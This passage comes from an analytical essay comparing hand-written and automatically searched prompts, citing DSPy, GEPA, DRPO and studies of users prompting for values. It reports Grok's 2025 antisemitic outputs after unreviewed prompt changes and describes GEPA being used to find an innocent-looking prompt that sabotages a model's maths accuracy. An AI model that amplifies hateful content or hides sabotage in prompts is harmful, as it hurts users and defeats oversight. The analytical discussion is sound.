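| Best prompt with the email pasted once | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Best prompt with the names in the email replaced | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Best prompt without the email | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

(The summary at the start of the case study swaps the best prompt's precision and recall.)

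The email was a professor's message about the project's aims and wasn't written for a model to read. Schulhoff added it for background and later pasted it in twice by accident. Removing the extra copy lowered the score, and so did pasting in three copies. Replacing the names for privacy lowered the score as much as removing the duplicate. Schulhoff and colleagues could not explain this and called prompting a "difficult to explain black art".

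Some sensible ideas also failed. When Schulhoff wrote "Question", "Reasoning" and "Answer" in full instead of using initials, the share of replies that the scoring program couldn't read rose from about 11% to 16%. Some of the differences may be noise, since F1 could shift by as much as 0.04 when Schulhoff reran the same prompt. The drops from 0.53 to 0.45 are larger than that, though not by much.

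The researchers then gave the task to DSPy, a framework that builds and scores candidate prompts automatically. Over 16 iterations it assembled a prompt with 15 labelled posts and one worked example that a model had written. On the 100 test posts, this prompt reached an F1 of 0.548, with a precision of 0.385 and a recall of 0.952. This corresponds to finding 20 of the 21 posts that showed entrapment, with 32 false alarms. Flagging every post would have given an F1 of about 0.35. Schulhoff's own prompts did much worse than DSPy's on the same posts.

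The automatic method clearly won, but the comparison is a narrow basis for a general claim because it involved only one expert and one task. DSPy also used a different version of GPT-4, and a single extra miss would have lowered recall by almost five percentage points. The researchers also tried a version of DSPy's process with slight manual changes and concluded that combining automation with human revision worked best.

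The time saved is harder to establish. *Beyond Manual Prompts* (chuckfinca, 2024) reports that Schulhoff said on a podcast that DSPy had beaten the result of the 20 hours of manual work within 10 minutes. This account is second-hand, and the 10 minutes can't include the time the coders spent labelling posts, though DSPy needed those labels to optimise the prompt.

### Prompt editing in companies

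In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) studied how people write prompts at work, using records from an internal IBM tool for experimenting with language models. They analysed 57 sessions, each by a different person, containing 1,523 edits in total. Sessions lasted 43 minutes on average, and people spent about 47 seconds on an edit before trying the prompt again.

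People most often edited a prompt by rewording part of it without changing its meaning. In 11% of edits, they undid or redid an earlier change, perhaps because they had forgotten how it turned out. The figure was 40% for edits to instructions about what the model should do when it doesn't know the answer. Those instructions matter for honesty, and people seem to have found them especially hard to get right.

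People also sometimes changed several things at once, so if the output improved, they couldn't tell which change was responsible. They made multiple changes in 22% of edits, and they changed the model or settings along with about a fifth of edits. The median session involved three models.

These figures don't show how long a typical prompt takes. Desmond and Brachman chose sessions with at least 20 attempts and a lot of editing, so shorter ones are missing. But people used the tool for early experiments, before any thorough evaluation, so 43 minutes leaves out much of the testing. The tasks included writing code and answering questions about documents, and the models dated from 2023. The wasted effort probably matters more than the time spent. Much of it came from poor record-keeping, which a better editing tool could fix without automating the writing of prompts.

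Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that one manual revision of the prompt for a single line of business can take weeks. Their automatic system completes a cycle in hours to days and usually runs weekly. These are calendar times, however, so a manual revision that takes three weeks may involve only a few days of work, with the rest spent waiting for reviews and meetings.

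The company compared its new system with the old one, which had a hand-written prompt, in a two-week randomised trial on live customers. The share of product and technical questions resolved without a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%. But the new system also changed how the chatbot looked up help articles, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the prompt. In a separate offline test of the prompt search, the best prompt's accuracy at routing requests rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. That test had only 30 requests, so the improvement was two more correct answers.

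### Three kinds of expertise

Schulhoff knew a great deal about language models but much less about suicide. When the model flagged too many posts, Schulhoff told it to count only explicit statements of feeling trapped. This instruction stayed in the best prompt, but it was wrong because clinical experts who had looked at the posts found that people could express entrapment indirectly. Schulhoff and colleagues later realised this and concluded that prompt writers need to work closely with people who know the subject.

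There was also a decision that neither skill with models nor clinical knowledge could settle alone. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but missing someone at risk is probably worse than a false alarm. A more general formula allows for this:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β of 1 gives the ordinary F1, and a β of 3 treats recall as three times as important as precision. With β at 3, the best prompt scores 0.76 and the plain description of entrapment scores 0.77, so by that measure the later hours of work brought no improvement. Someone responsible for the service has to choose β based on how many false alarms the service can handle and how many missed cases are acceptable.

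A company with all the skill it needs can still fail to control who makes such choices. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had two such failures in early 2025. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February Grok briefly blocked results that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

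In May, Grok began bringing up South African race relations in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In both cases a few words evidently had a strong effect on the model, and the problem was that the people who wrote them had no authority to decide what Grok should say.

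### The Grok incident of July 2025

After the May incident, xAI promised that nobody would be able to modify Grok's prompt without a review. But late on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot on X, the social network, and the update unexpectedly added a set of retired instructions to the prompt.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

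xAI found the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

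An instruction to match someone's tone would probably pass a test on ordinary posts but fails when the post is hateful, so a useful test would have to include hateful posts. According to xAI's full statement, reproduced on a Dutch web page called *groks instructies*, the company already tested Grok's system prompt before each release against a range of user types, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The statement does not make clear whether the July code update went through those tests. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) asked what evaluation had preceded the company's updates and whether there had been any warning signs.

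All of this comes from xAI, which had reason to prefer a simple technical explanation. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Yet Musk wrote on 12 July that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both political extremes, and that several hours of work on the system prompt hadn't solved the problem. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post, in which he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he is right, people are putting some of their work on prompts into problems that no prompt can fix.

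xAI responded by deleting the old instructions, simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the problem, and adding monitoring and further checks before release. None of these steps requires a program to write the prompt. A team can write prompts by hand and use software to test every new version, exactly as the model will receive it, on a few hundred difficult requests. The incident therefore gives good reason to automate testing but little reason to automate the writing of prompts.

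### The work that automation leaves

A search program can replace much of a prompt writer's skill with models. DSPy did well without the professor's email and without the mistaken rule about explicit statements. But it still depended on the labels and the score, which reflected subject knowledge and someone's judgement about what mattered.

Someone first has to collect example requests that resemble what users will send. For a safety prompt, these should include dangerous requests, harmless ones that look suspicious, and perhaps long conversations in which a user keeps pressing the model to comply. A program can't score a prompt on situations missing from its examples.

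Next, someone has to label them. In the suicide study, this took two coders trained in the relevant clinical concepts. A chatbot's values may be harder to label, since people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Whoever settles those disagreements is setting policy, even if they record their decisions as labels rather than instructions.

The scoring rule then determines what the program searches for. DSPy optimised F1 on the suicide posts, so it weighed missed cases against false alarms in the same questionable way as the manual work. A program will optimise a badly chosen score just as efficiently, and nothing in the search will reveal the mistake. At LinkedIn, people also wrote business rules that every candidate prompt had to follow, regardless of its score.

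When a task has no simple right answer, a judge model usually scores the output, and someone has to check the judge. At LinkedIn, three trained reviewers assessed replies without knowing which system had produced each one. The full set of judge scores, which rated such things as relevance and whether the help articles supported the reply, agreed with human labels 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a single overall score. The team needed the human labels to discover this difference.

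Finally, someone has to check the chosen prompt and be ready to withdraw it. LinkedIn tests each candidate for lost abilities, releases it in stages and keeps the previous version available. A careful team would take the same precautions with a hand-written prompt.

Some of this set-up is becoming easier to delegate. Willison (2026), a software developer, asked Claude Fable 5 to install DSPy and work out how to use it to evaluate and improve the system prompt of a database assistant. The model chose which smaller models to test on and produced several promising improvements. But a model that can do this can also draft a prompt, suggest difficult test requests and run them. This makes hand-writing less work too, so it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the two methods.

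### A break-even example

Whether automation saves labour depends largely on how often a team will reuse the preparation. Suppose a company wants a prompt that makes its chatbot cautious about medical questions without refusing ordinary ones. The hours in this table are invented.

| Task | Hand-written prompt | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the rules, once | 4 | 4 |
| Collecting and labelling example requests, once | 6 | 24 |
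| Building the scoring rule and checking the judge, once | 0 | 12 |
| Writing and revising, or running the search, per model | 10 | 1 |
| Checking the result, per model | 2 | 3 |
| **Total for one model** | **22** | **44** |
| **Total for ten models** | **130** | **80** |

For n models, the hand-written prompt takes 10 + 12n hours and the searched prompt takes 40 + 4n. The two are equal when

10 + 12n = 40 + 4n, so n = 3.75

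With these figures, automation takes twice as much labour as writing by hand if the company builds the prompt only once, and it starts to save labour at the fourth model.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In practice a team would probably not start again for each model. If it could use the old prompt as a good draft and spend only 5 hours by hand on each later model, ten models would take 67 hours, compared with 80 for automation. The total for automation would not match the total for handwriting until the 23rd model. Premise 1 could therefore be true, in that a good prompt takes days of skilled work, without automation taking fewer hours.

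However, the hand-written column assumes light testing, with only 6 hours for example requests. A team that takes safety seriously might build the full set of labelled requests and a checked judge whichever method it used. Both columns would then start at 40 hours, and automation would take less time from the first model, at 44 hours against 52.

Automation works better when the company often switches models, because it can reuse its labels each time. Frequent changes of policy favour hand-writing. If the company decides that the chatbot should now discuss drug doses with nurses, the team could add a sentence to a hand-written prompt and test it. With an automatic prompt, someone has to go back through the examples and change the labels, and may have to revise the judge as well.

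When prompts are fitted to each person's values, the labour depends on the number of users as well as the number of models. If every user needed a separate set of labelled examples, the developer would have to repeat most of the 40 hours of preparation for each one. Automation would be practical only if many users could share one set of requests and one scoring rule, with only each person's stated values changing.

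## Whether ordinary users can write such prompts

Premise 2 is that most people who would benefit from a good prompt can't write one. Writing one requires knowing what one values, putting it into instructions, and checking that the instructions work beyond the current conversation. A developer can share one set of test requests among many users only if each user can say what they value.

A novelist who wants honest criticism from a chatbot first has to know what kind, perhaps frank about the plot but gentler about the prose. Then the novelist has to find words that a model will follow as intended, and "be honest" may produce harsh criticism of everything. Even if the next reply is right, the model might go back to flattery next month, when the novelist sends a chapter they are obviously proud of.

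### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave ten people who were not AI experts a tool for designing chatbots without code. The participants were asked to improve a bot that talks someone through a recipe, and they could change only its prompt.

The participants typically chatted with the bot until it did something they disliked, added or reworded an instruction, and tried again. They instructed the bot much as they would have instructed a person. They preferred to tell it what to do rather than show it sample exchanges, although in-context examples were one of the better ways to steer models at the time.

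They also tended to judge an instruction by a single try, treating the problem as solved if it worked and deciding that the model couldn't do what they wanted if it failed. The tool had features for collecting conversations that had gone wrong and testing a new prompt against them, but the participants mostly continued by trial and error.

The users could often get the bot to behave more as they wanted in the current conversation, but they had little reason to believe the change would hold in others.

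The study had only ten participants and no expert group for comparison. Professional developers also judge edits by a handful of outputs, so some of these habits may be common to everyone who writes prompts. Regular chatbot use doesn't necessarily correct them. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) describes a user who relied on ChatGPT for daily work such as coding and email but still had trouble refining prompts.

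Models have changed more than users since the cooking bot study. The bot ran on GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT and much worse at following instructions than current chat models, so some of the participants' instructions would probably work at the first attempt today.

### Educators with newer models

Better models have not removed the problem with checking. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 educators in higher education who had taken an online course covering prompting and evaluating a model's output. The educators built 214 chatbots, such as tutors and course-policy assistants, and released 36 of them to real users. The conversations date from February 2025 to July 2026. The study tested similar abilities to the cooking experiment, but these educators had some training and were making tools for their own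 work.

The educators could say what they wanted a bot to do, but they were less thorough about what it should avoid. Every prompt gave the bot at least one job, except for 27 bots that still had the course's blank template. About 18% of the prompts mentioned neither limitations nor ethics, and fewer than 2% mentioned confidentiality.

The educators did little testing. Only 14% of the bots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision, and the median educator held three test conversations. That is usually too few to reveal even a fault that appears in one conversation in ten.

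The educators also tested their bots mainly as well-behaved users would. They had tried 91% of the ordinary uses that people later made of the bots, but only 6 of the 23 combinations of bot and misuse that users attempted, such as getting a particular tutor to write an assignment. Students often got tutors to hand over answers. In 92% of those failures, the prompt already told the bot not to give direct answers, but most of the educators who wrote these prompts had not tried to break that rule themselves.

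The prompts mostly worked, since 75% of the bots' replies to users matched them. Bots with more testing did not fail less often, but a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 36. Friendly test questions were also unlikely to prevent failures under pressure. Xiao and colleagues recommend one test conversation for each of five kinds of misuse that users attempted. Most people could manage five conversations, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this reduces failures.

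### Correcting an AI companion

Some people steer models towards their values without writing anything they would call a prompt. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They collected 77 social media complaints about discriminatory remarks and interviewed 20 people who had tried to correct their companions. One user complained that a bot had refused to listen to her because she was "just a woman".

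The researchers found seven strategies.

| Strategy | Interviewees who used it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting, regenerating or rewriting replies | 11 | Often only a temporary fix |
| Giving low ratings | 9 | One rating does little, many might help |
| Reasoning with the bot | 11 | Can last, but takes patience and repetition |
| Gentle persuasion | 6 | Can last within one long relationship |
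| Expressing anger | 7 | Sometimes works, but upsets the user |
| Changing the character's settings | 8 | Fewer remarks, though old conversations still have an influence |
| Stepping outside the role-play to object | at least 4 | A quick apology, then often a relapse |

Most of these strategies work as prompts do, by changing the text that the model continues. A user who rewrites the bot's reply by hand is supplying an in-context example, and one who edits the character's settings is editing something very like a system prompt. (Low ratings are different, because they work only if the company uses them in later training.)

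All 20 interviewees sometimes thought of their AI companion as a baby they could raise through patient teaching. One had made a bot gentler over many conversations, but found that it still made discriminatory remarks when approached from a new account, as one would expect if the improvement came from the conversation history and not from a change in the model's weights.

The evidence that these strategies work is users' own impressions over a short period. Those impressions may be too generous, because it is easy to get a model to agree. One interviewee was pleased that the AI argued at first but eventually came to share their view fully. A bot that adopts whatever view its user insists on would presumably adopt a bigot's view too. Persistence also didn't always work, and two people who argued with an AI companion for hours failed to change it and suffered considerable distress.

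These users were also unusually committed, with more than six months' experience and at least five hours of use a week. Fan and colleagues caution that some of the strategies may work less well for novices. They also worry that companies could use such efforts as an excuse to leave correcting bias to the people it hurts.

### Custom instructions from Reddit

Chatbot services let users save custom instructions that apply to all their conversations, which is as close as most people come to writing a system prompt. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, collected 128 of these from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Claude. They checked whether each one addressed any of ten problems in how a model conveys knowledge, such as when to hedge and how to cite sources. About 92% addressed at least one, and 80% addressed several.

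None of the instructions contains the word "sycophancy", the field's term for a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but many are meant to prevent it. One instruction is for the model to have interesting opinions "that don't have to be the same as mine". Evidently, people can describe a fault and ask for something better without using its technical name.

Users' requests about confidence are harder to assess. The users Clark and colleagues quote mostly want less hedging, and tell the model to skip disclaimers or apologies. That is reasonable if the disclaimers are boilerplate, but the model might also stop warning users when it is guessing. A user who cares about accuracy could therefore make the model less honest without noticing.

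Some instructions rest on a mistaken idea of how models work. One includes the line "temperature: 0.2" for data analysis. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, but the software that runs the model sets it, and writing it in an instruction doesn't change it. The model might write more soberly anyway, and the user would conclude that the setting had worked.

Clark and colleagues describe a "prompt sharing folklore" in which people copy prompts from sources they trust, without measurements of whether they work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave users a way to confirm that a model had followed their preferences when the researchers examined the companies' products. The collection of custom instructions from Reddit therefore shows that keen users can express quite subtle preferences, but it gives little evidence about whether their instructions work. People who post such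 instructions are also likely to be better at writing them than most users.

### Working out what one values

To write a good instruction, a person needs some idea of what it should achieve. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academic researchers to keep a diary of moments when a language model's help had not suited the situation. They then held four workshops of about three hours each, where participants worked out what had bothered them and imagined what they would like to do about it.

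Few of the problems in the diaries looked like a conflict of values at first. Participants described invented citations, code fixes that the model presented confidently but that didn't work, and mostly American material in response to a broad question about anti-slavery movements. When one participant who was planning mental health research asked about distress protocols, the model suggested that excluding people in crisis would make the design less true to lived experience.

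Workshop participants considered what had happened and why it mattered, and from this identified values such as research integrity and human care. People may therefore recognise a value more easily when a model violates it than when someone asks them to list their values. This would make standing prompts harder to write, because they have to be ready before the violation occurs. Values can also conflict within one person or group. One participant spoke of needing a good trade-off between reliability and sustainability.

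A questionnaire like the one Poole and Jahanbakhsh used makes this easier, because people only have to rate values already listed for them. But a general question about how much someone values caring for others would probably not reveal a firm view on interviewing people in a crisis.

Participants also differed in how they wanted to be involved. Some wanted finer control, such as sliders for trading one value against another, or a world map showing which regions an answer draws on, with a compass to shift its focus. Others proposed a shared library of good prompts or a daily limit on use. Several groups thought it was legitimate to decline to use the model when it conflicted with their values. One participant knew no prompt-engineering tricks and "wasn't really interested to learn".

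These were proposals rather than working tools, and some were vague about how a feature would operate. The participants were also academics whom the researchers had found through their own networks. People who put ideas into words less often at work may find the exercise harder.

### Whether the skill can be taught

How to teach prompting depends on why beginners fail. They may use the wrong words, or they may leave out information the model needs. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested both explanations on 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course and were trying to get a model to write short Python functions.

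The researchers tested the effect of vocabulary by swapping technical terms for others that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and having two Llama models write code from each version. Replacing a student's loose term with the standard one rarely helped. They also listed the facts that a prompt for each problem might need and tracked which ones the students included. Prompts with missing facts almost always failed.

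One problem was to calculate a grocery bill with tax. In the first prompt, a student explained how to multiply each price by its quantity, add up the results and apply the tax. For one basket this gives 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the code passed. Lucchetti and colleagues found that students who got stuck typically made trivial edits instead of adding the missing information.

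A short lesson might teach users to write better prompts. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) reports a randomised trial whose main analysis covered 55 engineering students. One group had a 45-minute lesson on describing a function's inputs, outputs and unusual cases, with a template to fill in. The other had an ordinary lesson of the same length on reading code. All the students wrote prompts for eight small programming problems before and after the lessons.

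Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the group that learned prompting and by 1.1 points in the other group. The estimated benefit of the prompting lesson was about three-quarters of a problem (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 1.53, p = 0.056), which narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because only the prompting group had done exercises in the same format as the test.

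Students' confidence rose more clearly than their skill. On a ten-point scale, confidence about prompting rose by 3.5 points among students who had the prompting lesson and by 2.2 points in the other group, although that group's lesson hadn't covered prompting and its prompting scores had barely changed. Confidence is evidently a poor measure of how well people prompt.

*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 30 novices wrote prompts for tasks such as building a trip-adviser chatbot. Training in how to state requirements clearly and completely produced gains of 20%, compared with 1% for conventional training in prompt engineering. Automatic prompt optimisation could not close the gap. A program may find better wording for a requirement, but it has no reliable way to supply one that the user never mentioned.

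The work by Lucchetti and colleagues and the trial of the 45-minute lesson both concern programming, but some of their findings probably apply to values too. The novelist would do better to tell the model what to do when a chapter can't be fixed than to look for a more technical word for "honest".

Useful feedback is much harder to get when prompting for values. The programming students had test cases with known answers, so they soon learned when their prompts were missing something. No such test shows whether a reply strikes the right balance between frankness and kindness, and the novelist might take months to notice a problem. A course on prompting for values would therefore have to teach people to invent difficult cases and judge the replies, which most of the educators still did not do for misuse after training.

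### Whether better models make the skill unnecessary

Much of this skill may be going out of date. Current models handle vague or clumsy requests far better than GPT-3 did. A user can also ask a model to interview them about their preferences, draft the instructions and suggest difficult cases to test them on.

Some evidence suggests that small changes in wording matter little on average. A technical report from Wharton found that changes such as added politeness affected GPT-4o's individual answers to a set of very hard questions but had minimal effect overall. This may help explain why people believe in magic phrases. Someone who adds "please" and gets a better answer will credit the word, though the answer might have improved anyway.

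A better model can give people more reason to change how they prompt. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues ran experiments with 3,750 people in total. In the one that MIT Sloan describes, nearly 1,900 people had 25 minutes to re-create a picture by typing instructions to an image generator. Nearly half of the improvement from a newer generator was due to changes in how people wrote their prompts. Those generators are now old, and the participants could compare each attempt with the target picture, whereas a user who wants a model to respect certain values has no such picture.

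There is also a limit that doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to go freelance, and the best advice depends on whether that person puts security or freedom first. If v is the value that comes first and r is the request, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | r) = P(r | v) × P(v) / P(r)

If both kinds of people would ask in the same words, P(r | v) is the same for both and equals P(r), so

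P(v | r) = P(v)

The request then contains no information about which value comes first. Suppose 70% of the people who ask put freedom first and 30% put security first. A model that has to guess will be wrong for at least 30% of them, however intelligent it is. In practice it may also assume the wrong proportions, given the default lean towards self-direction that Liscio and colleagues found.

A model with access to months of a user's conversations could better guess their values, because people with different values will ask for different things over that time. Demographic facts seem to be a poor substitute, since they barely improved the fit in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test.

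Users' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what they want. A user who responds warmly to praise seems to want more of it, but some people on Reddit wrote instructions specifically to stop a model from affirming whatever they said. The conversation alone may not show whether a user endorses a habit or would like to resist it.

The simplest remedy is for the model to ask users what they want. Someone who can't write a prompt can still answer a question such as "Would you rather hear about the risks or the opportunities first?" Software can then turn the answer into instructions, and some programs already rewrite users' prompts for them. This weakens premise 2 as an argument for automation, because people may need less help with wording than the premise assumes. Checking the replies is harder to do without the user. A judge model could score hundreds of replies for the novelist, but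 the novelist would first have to specify how frank the replies should be, and then read some of them to check the scores.

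## Automatic search for prompts in plain text

Premise 3 is that automatic prompts match or beat hand-written ones on the same model and the same measures. This is easy to test fairly for searched prompts, because a developer can swap one prompt for another and change nothing else. In the suicide study, a search program's prompt beat one that an expert had spent 20 hours on, but the task was sorting posts. The evidence on value-aligned behaviour is mixed. One program's prompts outscored URIAL, a hand-written prompt, on every model with usable figures. Another program's prompt made a model's advice fit its stated values less well than the hand-written version did.

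### The search loop

Most search programs repeat the same five steps.

1. A language model proposes several new versions of the current prompt.
2. The target model answers a set of test requests with each version in place.
3. A fixed rule or a judge model scores the answers.
4. A language model criticises the failures and suggests what in the prompt caused them.
5. The program keeps the best versions and starts the next round from those and the criticism.

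Suppose a developer starts with "You are a helpful assistant. Refuse anything harmful." The test set has ten harmful requests and ten harmless ones that sound suspicious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The score is

score = 1 − (h + o) / 2

where h is the harmful-compliance rate and o is the over-refusal rate. The model carries out one harmful request and refuses five harmless ones, so the prompt scores 1 − (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70.

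A critic model reads the six failures and reports that the model refused to explain how to kill a frozen computer process and how to tell whether a drink has been spiked, apparently because of the alarming words. It also reports that the model explained how to read a partner's private messages because the user sounded worried. The proposing model then writes three new versions of the second sentence.

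| Version | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Refuse anything harmful." | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.70 |
| A: "Refuse only if the answer would help someone hurt a person. Ignore alarming words." | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.85 |
| B: "Refuse anything harmful, illegal or risky." | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| C: "Judge a request by what the answer would let someone do. Refuse help with hurting or spying on people." | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 |

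The program keeps C and A, drops the other two, and begins the next round.

C beat A by a single request, which could easily be luck, and luck matters more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 50 prompts are all equally mediocre, and each gets any given request right 80% of the time. The chance that one of them gets at least 19 out of 20 right is

20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.07

If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. The program would then report 95% accuracy for a prompt that is less accurate than that, so a developer has to retest the winning prompt on requests not used in the search.

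### Learning from written criticism

A score of 0.70 gives the proposing model very little idea of what to change. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search program that relies much more on the criticism. They state its aim as finding the prompts Π that maximise

E[ μ( Φ(x; Π), m ) ], using at most B runs

Here x is a request, Φ(x; Π) is the system's output, m is whatever the grader needs (such as a correct answer), and μ is a score from 0 to 1.

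GEPA divides the example requests into one set to learn from and another for comparing prompts. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch from the first set. It saves the model's reasoning and its calls to other software, along with any text that the grading produced, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria. A language model reads this record and the current prompt, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revision. GEPA then runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the score is higher, GEPA adds the revised prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole second set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

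Human graders can also write down why they marked a reply up or down, and GEPA can pass their reasons to the model that revises the prompt. Written reasons might suit personal values better than a score alone, since the academics in the diary study seemed to recognise a value most easily when a reply had violated it.

GEPA also has an unusual way of choosing which prompt to revise. A greedy search always revises the prompt with the best average, and a beam search keeps a fixed number of top prompts, as in the example above. Both can spend the whole budget polishing one idea. GEPA looks at each request separately. Suppose three prompts receive these invented scores out of 10:

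| Prompt | Sharpening a knife | Testing a spam filter | Tracking an ex-partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| R | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.3 |

P is best on two requests and Q on one, so GEPA revises P with probability 2/3 and Q with probability 1/3. It does not revise R, which has the same average score as Q but is not best on any request. GEPA keeps Q because it contains something useful about stalking that P lacks. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.84 to 61.28, while greedy selection reached 54.89 and beam search 53.95.

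Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, mostly maths and questions that require looking things up. The task most related to values is a privacy task, in which a system has to delegate work to another model without revealing personal information. These are the results with GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Prompt | Average of six tasks | Privacy task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 53.03 | 78.57 |
| Trace | 56.30 | 74.18 |
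| MIPROv2 | 58.67 | 83.37 |
| TextGrad | 59.14 | 85.68 |
| GEPA | 65.22 | 94.47 |
| GEPA, using prompts it found with Qwen3 8B | 62.03 | 90.05 |

GEPA did better than the other search programs, Trace, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, and its prompts kept most of their gain when researchers moved them from a weaker model to a stronger one. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, although it used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task and reinforcement learning used 24,000. On the sixth task, competition maths, reinforcement learning scored 38 and GEPA scored 32.

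However, the table has no results for a prompt written by an expert. The system began with simple prompts, and the one that Agrawal and colleagues print is a single line asking for a search query based on a question and a summary. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, such as to search for the wider region when the summary covers only one parish. A person might have written much the same thing in an afternoon. So the results show that search does far better than prompts written with almost no effort, which is not enough to establish premise 3. Search can also make results worse, as Trace left the privacy score four points below its starting value.

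The search loop optimises whatever score it is given. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and used GEPA to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at maths while still stating the task correctly. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction, and few readers would have guessed that it was harmful. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began ending its replies with the answer placeholder instead of the answer.

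### A searched prompt against URIAL

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests premise 3 more directly. Their program, DRPO, searches for a system prompt and some in-context examples, the same two components that make up URIAL. They compared DRPO with URIAL on the benchmark that URIAL's designers built.

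DRPO improves the examples first. It starts with 16 example requests, each with an answer. Three come from URIAL, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other 13. Half of the requests are unethical and half ask for information. GPT-4 Turbo grades and rewrites each answer five times. When a user later sends a request, DRPO adds the two most similar examples to the prompt.

It then searches for a system prompt suited to the particular model, starting from a line such as "You are a helpful assistant." The search is a beam search that keeps two prompts at a time. GPT-4 Turbo writes three revisions of each in each of 20 rounds, so the search tries about 2 × 3 × 20 = 120 prompts. Writing, running and grading each prompt takes three model calls, and choosing the criteria takes another 20, for about 380 calls in all. Improving the 16 examples takes 176 more. The search needs few calls partly because each round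 uses only one test request, so it can keep a prompt just because the prompt happened to suit that request.

The main novelty is the scoring. A single set of criteria would suit some requests badly, since a question about yesterday's news calls for an admission of ignorance and a question about grief calls for tact. The judge therefore chooses between two and five criteria for each request from a list of 14, including factuality, empathy, safety and the acknowledgement of limitations. It can also add its own. If R_q is the set it chooses for request q, the reward for a reply σ is the plain average

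R(σ | R_q) = (1 / |R_q|) Σ r(σ), summed over the criteria r in R_q

If a model invents an answer about the news, it gets a low score on the limitations criterion, and the next version of the prompt may include an instruction to acknowledge when it has no access to the information.

For the final comparison, another version of GPT-4 Turbo rated the replies to 800 requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

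| Model | Basic prompt | URIAL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.83 | 3.78 (doubtful) | 3.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 |

(URIAL's scores are lower here than in Lin and colleagues' tests, at least partly because the judge is newer and stricter and the average leaves out safety.)

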